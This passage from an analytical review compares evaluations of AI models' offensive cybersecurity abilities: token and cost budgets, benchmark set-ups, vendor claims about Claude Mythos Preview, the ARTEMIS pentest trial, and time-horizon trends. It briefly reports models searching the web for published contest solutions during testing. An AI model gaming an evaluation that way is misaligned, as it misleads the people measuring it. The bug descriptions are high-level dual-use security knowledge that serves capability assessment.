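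| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 17.3% | 3.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 points |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 moved from third place to first. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 at that setting is small enough to be due to chance, but its gain from the extra reasoning is much larger, too large to be due to chance. The starting points differed slightly, because GPT-5 used its minimal reasoning setting while the other models had reasoning switched off. Every model had 100 turns, so reporting only the turn limit would have left out the setting that mattered most for GPT-5.

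### Replaying a run under a smaller budget

Researchers can use the logs of finished attempts to estimate the effect of a smaller budget without running the agent again. They count an attempt as a failure if it had not succeeded by the point where it would have reached the smaller limit. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did this for Cybench in *Beyond Success Rate*. Their agents made three attempts at each of 39 challenges, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and the researchers then applied a limit of $0.80 to the same logs.

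| Model | Limit of $0.80 | Full run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0 points |

GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 shrinks from 36 points to 20 with the larger budget. Part of the drop is probably a ceiling effect, because GPT-5.5 had already solved nearly everything at $0.80.

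In the logs, raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased its average cost per success by about 40%. The additional successes each cost about four and a half times as much as those under the lower limit.

Replay can't show what would happen with a larger budget than the original one. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained nothing in the table because its original runs had a limit of $0.75, so an $0.80 limit cut none of them short. With a larger budget, it might have improved as much as Opus 4.8 did.

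Replay also can't show how an agent would behave if it knew its budget was small. Kassianik and colleagues did not tell their agents about the cost limit, so an agent with a real $0.80 limit would presumably have started the same way. An agent that knew the limit might skip slow analysis or submit its best guess early. Its user might also prefer several short attempts to one long one. The same caution applies to every cumulative success curve, because researchers calculate the scores at small budgets from long runs.

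The alternative is to run the agent separately at each budget, but then luck can obscure the budget's effect. Kassianik and colleagues did this once, in a test where DeepSeek v4 Flash investigated recorded attacks. It scored 73.0% with a $2.10 limit and 73.9% with a $4.20 limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The runs with the higher limit even cost less in total. Replay avoids this problem because both scores come from the same attempts.

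### Tokens, hours, turns or money

Two models given equal budgets in one unit, such as turns, usually have unequal budgets in others, such as tokens. Turns are the least reliable unit, since one turn can contain a single short command or a long stretch of reasoning. Token use can also grow much faster than the number of turns. When McFadyen and colleagues converted the turn limits on a software engineering test into tokens, 50 turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million, or about 34 times as many. This is probably in large part because an agent rereads much of its history at every turn.

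A limit on tool calls can also favour models that make fewer calls. On Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash made an average of 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 24 for Opus 4.8. Most models solved nearly all of their successful challenges within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving challenges after 800. It also cost less than half as much per success as Opus 4.8. A low limit on calls would therefore hurt DeepSeek v4 Flash most, even though a low limit on spending would hurt it less than Opus 4.8.

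Token counts don't depend on prices or on how busy a company's servers are, which makes them useful for comparing models over time. But testers have to agree on which tokens to count. McFadyen and colleagues count all the tokens a model reads, writes and uses for reasoning, while some published limits cover only the text it writes. Even with the same counting rule, a token from a large model can take far more computing power than one from a small model.

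Wall-clock time matters most when attackers and defenders are racing, for example when attackers try to exploit a flaw before users install the patch. It also depends on things that have little to do with a model's skill, such as server speed and the number of agents working in parallel. If a company doubled the speed of its servers, its model could score higher on a two-hour test even if the model stayed the same.

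Comparing models by dollar cost comes closest to what a buyer or attacker cares about, and it can reverse a ranking. In ExploitGym, with two hours per task, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.7 on 7. Opus 4.7 tended to give up early, which reduced its successes but also saved money. Its average attempt cost $3.40, compared with $21.76 for Opus 4.6. That works out at about $436 per success for Opus 4.7 and $1,303 for Opus 4.6, so the newer model did better per dollar. Both figures are rough because they are based on so few successes.

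Companies may charge different amounts to run the same open-weight model. Kassianik and colleagues used the average price from three providers for such models. Prices also change, and a fixed limit of $2 per attempt would buy more tokens after a price cut, so scores at that limit could rise even if no model had improved.

The best unit therefore depends on the comparison. Tokens are best for comparing models across years, money for estimating what an attacker could afford, and hours for estimating how quickly defenders must act. Testers who log all three can draw a separate curve for each, but many don't publish enough for readers to do the same. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 publications and leaderboards that report scores on the benchmarks they studied, and found that 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost limit.

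## Published claims and field trials of particular systems

Most of the experiments so far changed one condition and kept the others roughly constant. Companies announcing a new model or product rarely do this. They choose targets, tools and budgets that suit their system, then report what it found. Such a report can show that a system found a certain bug under certain conditions, but usually not whether an older model would have found it with the same help.

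### Claude Mythos Preview and the attempts to match it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model worked in a sandbox that contained the project's source code, a running copy of the program and debugging tools. It first rated how likely each file was to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then searched different files, starting with the highest-rated, and a final agent discarded reports of minor problems.

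Other companies used two of the bugs as test cases. The 17-year-old FreeBSD bug is fairly simple. The program copies up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with room for 96, which lets an attacker take over the server. The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug, which lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, is much harder to spot because it combines a missing check, a calculation that overflows, and a write to an invalid memory address.

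Days later, the security company AISLE challenged the idea that finding such bugs required a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small or cheap models only the functions that contained the bugs. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) replied that five other models missed both bugs unless they had extremely revealing hints. Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, used a simple scanning program that gave cheap models whole files.

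| Test | What the models received | Attempts | FreeBSD bug | OpenBSD bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole project, running program, debugging tools | About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD | Found and exploited | Found |
| Fort, one function | The function, background and some hints; no tools | 8 models, one request each | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 in full |
| Semgrep, one function | The function and a general prompt | 3 flagship models, 8 runs each | 24 of 24 | At least two of the three parts in 14 of 24 |
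| Semgrep, whole file | The file and a general prompt | 5 models, 8 runs each | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40, in part |
| Fort, whole file | The file, AI-written notes, text search, several rounds of review | 6 models, 3 runs each | 13 of 18 | Not reported |

The results conflict less than the headlines do. Both companies found that models could easily recognise the FreeBSD bug when shown only the relevant function. Semgrep could still say that no model had found it, because it gave full marks only to answers that named the size limit or the 304-byte overflow, whereas Fort accepted any answer that identified the overflow.

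The results of the whole-file tests differ more, but the tests also used different set-ups. GPT-5.4, which was tested in both, reported the FreeBSD bug as its main finding in two of eight runs with Semgrep's prompt and detected it in all three runs with Fort's program. A difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the notes and rounds of review probably helped, though the scoring rules also differed. Luck also affects the results. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's program on about 50 files with two open-weight models, and both seemed at first to miss the bug.

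Semgrep's test is also much smaller than Anthropic's search. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight whole-file runs, but eight failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 31%. Anthropic's thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

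None of these tests ran Mythos Preview and the cheaper models on the same two bugs under the same conditions. Carlini and colleagues came closer in a different test, which gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two least serious categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, while neither older model took full control of any. In a separate test on known Firefox bugs, Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts. Its lead was therefore much larger in exploiting bugs than in finding them.

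Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) similarly concludes that the advance in exploitation is clear but the advance in discovery is uncertain, because spending rose at the same time. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits under Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. One of them, Mozilla, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Without knowing the budget for each effort, nobody can tell how much of that increase came from the model.

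### What each company can claim

Anthropic's best evidence that its newest model makes the difference is its comparison of models at the same 7,000 starting points, along with results from outside testers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it gains if customers credit the newest one for the results.

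AISLE's best evidence is that its program also found new bugs. Fort used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, to scan about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, and maintainers confirmed some of the results. The scan and all the related tests cost less than $100. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* also counts three publicly recorded FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle, but doesn't compare how serious the bugs were or how much work they took. AISLE sells a system that can use any company's models, so it gains if the system matters more than the model.

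Semgrep's best evidence is the gap in results between its own two tests, which used the same models and differed mainly in how much code the models were given. The gap shows that much of the result in Fort's first test came from narrowing the search to one function. Semgrep sells tools that search code for suspicious patterns, and it recommends using such tools to choose which code a language model examines.

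### The missing false-alarm rate

Readers also need to know how often a bug finder reports a bug in code that has none, because a model that called every function vulnerable would have found both bugs every time. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, points out that Anthropic had not published this rate for Mythos Preview's unfiltered output.

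After a reader raised the same problem with AISLE's test, Fort gave six of the small models the FreeBSD function with the bug fixed. They still flagged it as vulnerable in 12 of 18 runs. If one file in 100 contained a real bug, a scanner that wrongly flagged two-thirds of clean files would raise about 66 false alarms for every real bug. The false alarm rate on ordinary code should be lower, because a fixed function looks almost the same as the vulnerable version.

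Fort's scanning program did much better, raising no alarm about the fixed bug in 17 of 18 runs, but that count excludes any other false alarms in the same file. The full kernel scan left hundreds of reports after the program's own review, and Fort examined only the top 30 to 40 closely, so the false-alarm rate for the whole scan is unknown. Semgrep did not test its models on fixed code.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) partly fills the gap for Mythos Preview. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 reports that the model had rated high or critical, and 1,587 (90.6%) were real. This figure is the share of selected reports that were correct, not the share of clean code that would trigger a report. Filtering also raised it, since agents could run the program to confirm a suspected bug. AddressSanitizer catches nearly all false alarms about memory flaws, but no equally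 reliable check exists for logic errors such as the dental clinic's invoice flaw.

Later records raise doubts about Anthropic's figures but don't settle whether they are accurate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public list of reports about five months after the launch. Developers had fixed 202 of the bugs, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 reports. But a withdrawn report isn't necessarily a false alarm, and another 2,096 reports had no confirmed fix yet. Among bugs whose severity both Claude and the developers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the developers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own vulnerability data.

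Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and one was a genuine vulnerability. Epoch AI counts the other four as false alarms, while Garrity counts three as false alarms and one as an ordinary bug. The false-alarm rate is 80% or 60%, depending on whether a real bug with no security impact counts as a false alarm.

### High scores on CyberGym, low scores on BB Arena

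By August 2026 the leading systems had almost solved CyberGym, which gives agents the source code and a description of the bug. *Ranked First on CyberGym*, by the security vendor TrendAI, lists the company's own system at 97.0%, Microsoft's at 91.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. TrendAI argues that a better model adds a few points to the score, while a better system adds 50.

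Its own result doesn't support a figure that large. The system's main model was Opus 4.6, which Epoch AI lists at 74% on CyberGym. That leaves 23 points for everything else, including six other models.

The system also had far more to work with than a model attempting each task from scratch. TrendAI developed it over 60 rounds and kept a store of more than 15,500 inputs that had triggered bugs before. Each success or failure informed later attempts, including those on other bugs in the same project. About 30% of its proofs came from fuzzing and other conventional methods that could start from the stored inputs, with no calls to a language model. The 97% therefore reflects long preparation and a large library of examples, and is weak evidence of how the system would do on an unfamiliar project.

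Scores this high also make it hard to distinguish between systems. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the intended bug, which would put the practical limit near 95%. TrendAI's score is above that, so either that limit is too low or repeated attempts can find the intended bug despite some vague descriptions.

Other tests are still far from this ceiling. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on 25 November 2026, ranks models on 100 private targets, which it calls labs. The best, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12, although it had scored 84.5% on CyberGym. That 72.5-point gap may look like the cost of losing the source code, but much more changed:

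| | CyberGym | BB Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Source code and a description of the bug | A running website or programming interface, with no hints |
| Flaws | Memory flaws in open-source programs | Flaws in web applications and interfaces |
| Success | One input that crashes only the unpatched program | Four linked steps, all proved |
| Targets | Public bugs | Private targets |
| Scaffold | Chosen by each entrant | The same for every model |
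| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 12% |

The success rule alone has a large effect on scores. Claude Opus 5 proved 178 of the 400 steps, or 44.5%, twice its share of fully solved labs. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 129 steps, or 32%. Counting steps instead of labs would narrow the gap between its lab and CyberGym scores by 20 points, with no change in the information available to it.

Time and spending also varied between models. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 10 minutes and $2 per lab, compared with 24 minutes and $9 for Claude Opus 5. The newer GPT-6 Sol averaged about 6 minutes and $0.45, and solved five labs. Its lower score could be due to chance or to stopping too early.

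The model ranked first in BB Arena may also not be the strongest, because the ranking left out 11 of the 31 model configurations after safety refusals stopped them in more than 10 labs. BB Arena sells black-box labs for training AI, which gives it a reason to show that current models do badly on them.

### Test settings in developers' reports

When AI developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Epoch AI collected cybersecurity scores from system cards and other company reports up to June 2026, and found that the settings varied from test to test:

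| Test | What the model received | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CVE-Bench | No source code or description of the flaw | 34 of the benchmark's 40 | Average success rate of one attempt |
| OpenAI, hacking contest tasks | Not specified | Mostly the hardest level only | 16 runs, scored as best of 12 |
| OpenAI, simulated networks | A goal and a network to attack | 15 | Success in any of 16 |
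| Anthropic, smart contracts | The contract's code | 405 | Success in any of 8 |

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Epoch AI gives no token limits for any of these four tests.

The number of attempts can change a score more than a new model does. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in 8 attempts, 72% in 12 and 81% in 16. OpenAI's rule for contest tasks is ambiguous because it counts the best set of 12 runs out of 16. If that means the 12 most successful runs, one success anywhere in the 16 is enough, so the score is effectively the best of 16.

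Using 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks matters less, but a score of 80% on those 34 could still mean anything from 68% to 83% on the full benchmark, depending on how the model would do on the other six. OpenAI also changed its set-up for contest tasks between the models o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI treats the older and newer scores as results from separate tests.

Versions of a model released under the same name can differ in ability. Some early comparisons found GPT-5.5 about equal to an early internal version of Mythos Preview. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was much better at building exploits.

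A more detailed developer report shows how much a reader can work out when the settings are available. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested Anthropic's models on one-days, also called N-days. Each model had three trials per bug:

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 18 | 21 |
| Code | The change made to the source code | Both compiled versions, decompiled code and a list of changed functions |
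| Other help | Severity rating and name of the component | Microsoft's public notice and many function names |
| Token limit | 3 million per trial | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview: PoCs | 14 (78%) | 18 (86%) |
| Mythos Preview: exploits | 8 (44%) | 8 (38%) |
| Opus 4.8: PoCs | 11 (61%) | 15 (71%) |
| Opus 4.8: exploits | 2 (11%) | 0 |

Both models produced proofs of concept for a larger share of the Windows bugs than of the Firefox bugs, although they had no source code for Windows. This doesn't show that source code was useless or harmful, because the bugs were different, the Windows notices gave information that the Firefox test withheld, and the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. In both tests, the models could also see what the patch had changed, which may matter more than whether they read it as source or decompiled code.

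Counting the best of three trials probably made the older models look closer to Mythos Preview, because extra attempts help only a model that sometimes fails. A model that succeeds on a bug half the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in three trials. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 trials on each Firefox bug, Mythos Preview produced a PoC every time for seven bugs, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

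Readers could infer too much from the headline exploit numbers. On Firefox, the models attacked the standalone JavaScript engine rather than the complete browser, and they started from a working proof of concept. On Windows, Mythos Preview's eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. The Windows results are good evidence that someone with this model could turn some new patches into attacks quickly and cheaply.

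### ARTEMIS beside ten professionals

In their trial on a university network, Lin and colleagues ran two versions of their agent ARTEMIS, one using only GPT-5 and the other using a mixture of models.

| | Professionals | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 10 hours, spread over up to four days | 16 hours, of which the first 10 counted |
| Tools | Command line and graphical programs | Command line only |
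| Parallel work | One person | Up to eight sub-agents, 2.8 on average |
| Cost | $2,000 each | $291 or $944 for the full 16 hours |

The professionals received student-level accounts. The network's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that its defences would normally have blocked, so the results don't show how well anyone could avoid detection.

Lin and colleagues gave each vulnerability points for how hard it was to find and exploit, then added from one point for a minor issue to eight for a critical one. Testers earned less if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it. The formula deducted nothing for false reports, which helped ARTEMIS. Two of the 11 reports from the better version of ARTEMIS were wrong, as were five of the 11 from the other version. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports.

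The better version came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would still be second on severity alone and third on difficulty or on the number of valid findings. But second place was the better of two results. The GPT-5 version came seventh with 53.2, and the average of the two scores would have come fourth.

ARTEMIS outscored other agents partly because it ran longer. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2, OpenAI's Codex 38.6 and the simpler agent CyAgent 19.4. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours. On Cybench's shorter tasks, ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored almost the same with GPT-5 (48.6% and 45.9%), which suggests that the scaffold mattered more on the large network.

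The lack of a graphical interface hurt ARTEMIS in one case and helped it in another. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page that ARTEMIS struggled to use. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals' browsers would not open. ARTEMIS could connect from the command line and skip the browsers' security check.

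Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. It then found each one at least once, and they conclude that it had more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them. However, the hints came with up to two more hours for each attempt, and the researchers ran each combination of bug and hint only once, so extra time or luck could explain some of the finds.

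Lin and colleagues put the GPT-5 version at $18 an hour and a professional at $60, but this comparison leaves out the work of someone who watched the agents at all times and could stop them. If a company had to pay for that supervision, it could lose much of the saving. The trial shows that a well-built agent could compete with professionals on this network for ten hours, but ten people and one run of each version are too few to establish which would usually do better.

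## Measurements of capability trends over time

To estimate how fast AI is improving at hacking, researchers have to compare systems released months or years apart. If budgets, tools or tasks also change over that period, the measured trend includes the effects of those changes.

### How researchers calculate a time horizon

Many recent trends use time horizons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the method for software engineering, and Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied it to hacking. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. Peters gives the curve as

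P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − β)))

where P is the model's chance of success, β is the difficulty of the task and θ is the ability of the model. The method uses the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. When β equals θ, the model succeeds half the time, so θ is the logarithm of its 50% horizon. The slope a determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A 50% horizon of three hours means that a model is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take people three hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for three hours or can do every shorter task. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of human time, the same model has an 80% horizon of only 36 minutes, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

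Researchers plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The doubling time is the number of months the fitted horizon takes to double. If the doubling time is D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year, which is 2.8 when D is 8 and 5.9 when D is 4.7.

### AISI's trend at a fixed token cap

In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI considers it unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

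The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates of 4.1 to 5.0 months, so horizons still grow roughly fivefold to eightfold a year. METR's results for software engineering imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But AISI gives no starting date for the November estimate, so part of the change from 8 months to 4.7 could come from fitting the line to a different period.

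AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task makes models from different years comparable and also keeps the horizon measurable. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often, even in AISI's simple scaffold, that there are too few failures to show where success starts to fall, and AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

Even with the cap, AISI is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Only six take human experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap, so its earlier failure on that task was due to the budget.

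Six tasks are also too few to estimate a horizon precisely. If a model solves all six, its true success rate on tasks of that length could still be as low as 61%, at the 95% confidence level. That is below the 80% threshold AISI uses, so a perfect result doesn't prove that the model's 80% horizon has reached eight hours.

### Lyptus Research's trend and one larger budget

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own time-horizon estimates in 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that Lyptus tested models released between 2019 and 2026 on seven sets of tasks, including Cybench and CyberGym. The newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% time horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours and were above the fitted trends.

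| Estimate | Models released | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | From 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The acceleration from 9.8 months to 5.7 depends partly on the only three models from before 2024 that Lyptus tested: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

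The newest result depended heavily on the token budget. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. That 3.4-fold increase equals 1.76 doublings, which would take about 10 months on a trend that doubles every 5.7 months. Someone comparing two models with these two budgets could therefore mistake the effect of the larger budget for that much progress.

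However, budget may not explain all of the increase. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, describes the larger-budget test as a rerun of the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, those tasks got a second try as well as more tokens. The rerun could turn failures into successes, but the model had no chance to fail a task it had already solved.

A second try can greatly extend the measured horizon, even with no extra tokens. If the model solves tasks of a certain length half the time and its attempts are independent, rerunning only the failures would raise its success rate on those tasks to 75%. With the slope of 0.6 used above, this would extend a horizon of 3.1 hours to about 8.6. This is an extreme case, since real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, a second try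 adds nothing. Researchers could rerun the same failures with 2 million tokens to separate the effect of a second try from that of extra tokens.

The 10.5-hour figure also appears to exceed the length of any task tested, since the longest human time listed in the summary is 6.8 hours. If the listed ranges cover every task, the estimate that GPT-5.3 Codex succeeds half the time on 10.5-hour tasks comes from extending the fitted curve.

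### How budgets can speed up or slow down a trend

If we accept the increase from 3.1 to 10.5 hours as an effect of budget alone, we can estimate how growing budgets would distort a trend. A fivefold budget multiplied the horizon by 3.4, so

horizon ∝ budget^0.76

since 5^0.76 is about 3.4. Each doubling of the budget then adds 0.76 doublings to the horizon.

If models' true doubling time is 5.7 months, their horizon doubles 2.1 times a year. If testers also double their budgets every year, that adds 0.76 doublings, so the measured horizon doubles 2.86 times a year, or once every 4.2 months. Readers would overestimate the rate of progress by about a third.

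The exponent of 0.76 comes from one model at two budgets. If half of the 1.76 doublings came from the second try, the exponent would be 0.38 and the apparent doubling time would be 4.8 months. Older models may also gain less from extra tokens. The calculation shows that growing budgets could affect measured trends, but it can't be used to correct a published one.

A fixed budget prevents this kind of inflation, but it can make progress look slower than it is if newer models gain more from extra tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues found. Imagine an older model, released a year before GPT-5.3 Codex, that fits Lyptus's 5.7-month trend at 2 million tokens:

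| Budget and assumption | Older model's horizon | GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 43 minutes | 3.1 hours | 5.7 months |
| 10 million, both gain equally | 2.4 hours | 10.5 hours | 5.7 months |
| 10 million, older model gains nothing | 43 minutes | 10.5 hours | 3.1 months |

The Decoder reports that Lyptus's researchers take the result at 10 million tokens as a sign that they are underestimating the rate of progress. The result shows that the smaller budget understates what GPT-5.3 Codex can do. But the estimated rate would be too low only if older models gained less from the same increase in tokens, as in the last row. McFadyen and colleagues' results make that likely, though Lyptus would have to rerun the older models to measure the difference.

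### How long a task takes a person

A time horizon also depends on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. If researchers overestimate all these times by the same factor, every horizon rises by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. If they overestimate longer tasks by a larger factor, the doubling time appears shorter than it is. For example, if each real doubling in task length were measured as 1.2 doublings, a true doubling time of 5.7 months would appear to be 4.75 months.

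The longest tasks, which determine the newest models' time horizons, often have the least reliable human completion times. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timed results for the six longest tasks.

Peters had no budget to hire experts, so for Cybench the study used "first blood" times, which record how long the first successful team took to solve each problem in the original contest. The fastest of many strong teams is likely to be much quicker than a typical professional, which shortens the horizon. But a team may have worked on other problems first, which would make the recorded time too long. Peters estimated most of the other times with help from an AI model, using some of the Cybench times as reference points.

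Based on the contest times, the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software engineering. In a discussion of the work, Peters agreed that these times could be a significant reason for the gap.

Lyptus used all five of Peters's sets of tasks and added two more, but it drew on ten security professionals for its human times. Its call for participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered them tasks matched to their skills. Specialists should be faster than security professionals in general, so matching also tends to shorten the horizon. Even so, most of the times on the four sets below became longer:

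| Tasks | Human times in Peters's study | Human times in Lyptus's study |
|---|---|---|
| NL2Bash (short commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode (beginner contests) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF (student contests) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench (expert contests) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

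Some of these changes may come from task selection, since Lyptus used fewer tasks. Still, the shortest tasks became longer, while the longest Cybench task dropped from 25 hours to 6.3. This narrower range leaves fewer doublings between an old model and a new one, which may partly explain why Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, compared with Peters's 5 months.

Combining the two studies would give an implausibly fast trend. The best horizon was six minutes for models released in spring 2025 and about 3.1 hours for models released in February 2026. That is a 31-fold rise in roughly ten months, or a doubling time of two months. Lyptus's own trend implies only a 3.4-fold rise over that period. The remaining factor of nine probably comes largely from differences in human times and budgets. Peters allowed 15 to 25 tool calls and one attempt per task, whereas Lyptus allowed 2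 million tokens.

Human times also have to be measured with the same information that the model receives. Suppose a task takes an expert four hours, but only one hour with a description of the bug. If the model receives the description and researchers still label it a four-hour task, they will overstate the model's horizon. Agents normally receive a description in CyberGym tasks, so a horizon reported on those tasks needs human times measured with that description.

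Contest problems can give the model an advantage that is harder to remove, because it may have seen published solutions in training to problems that were new to the original teams. Peters also caught models searching the web for published solutions and had to restrict their network access.

### Comparisons that need no human times

Researchers can compare models without relying on human completion times by counting how many months earlier another model reached the same score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used this method to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best models whose weights are private. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to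 10 months.

These lags did not depend on the token cap. AISI first measured them on the 70 tasks that allow comparison with older results, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. When it repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same private models. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

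The lag also depends on the kind of task. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

Simulated networks can show that newer models are better, but pass-or-fail results reveal little about how fast models are improving. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's harder network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted route for attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. These results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol came close or how much harder a network the newer models could handle.

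Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, which could exaggerate its improvement over the older model if that model did not benefit equally.

### Forescout's tests in 2025 and 2026

Some trends compare tests that differed in more than the model. In 2026 the security company Forescout repeated four tasks from 2025. In two of them the model had to find a flaw in a short piece of code, and in the other two it had to build a working exploit. In 2025, 55% of models failed at finding flaws and 93% at building exploits. In 2026 all models found both flaws, and half built at least one exploit.

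In 2025 Forescout tested 50 models, including poor ones sold on criminal forums. In 2026 it tested eight, which were either updated versions of the best earlier models or new ones that had done well on other benchmarks. This selection would have raised the success rate even if no model had improved.

The way Forescout ran the models also changed. In 2025 a researcher talked to the model and carried out its instructions. In 2026 the model was an agent that could run commands and use analysis tools by itself. Five developers have a model in both years' published results, which allows a closer comparison:

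| Tasks completed by the five developers' models | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Build an exploit | 5 of 10, with a person's help | 3 of 10, without help |

Better models probably explain much of the improvement in finding flaws, because those tasks mainly require reading a short program. The new tools or larger model sizes may also explain some of it. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, grew from 72 billion to 397 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

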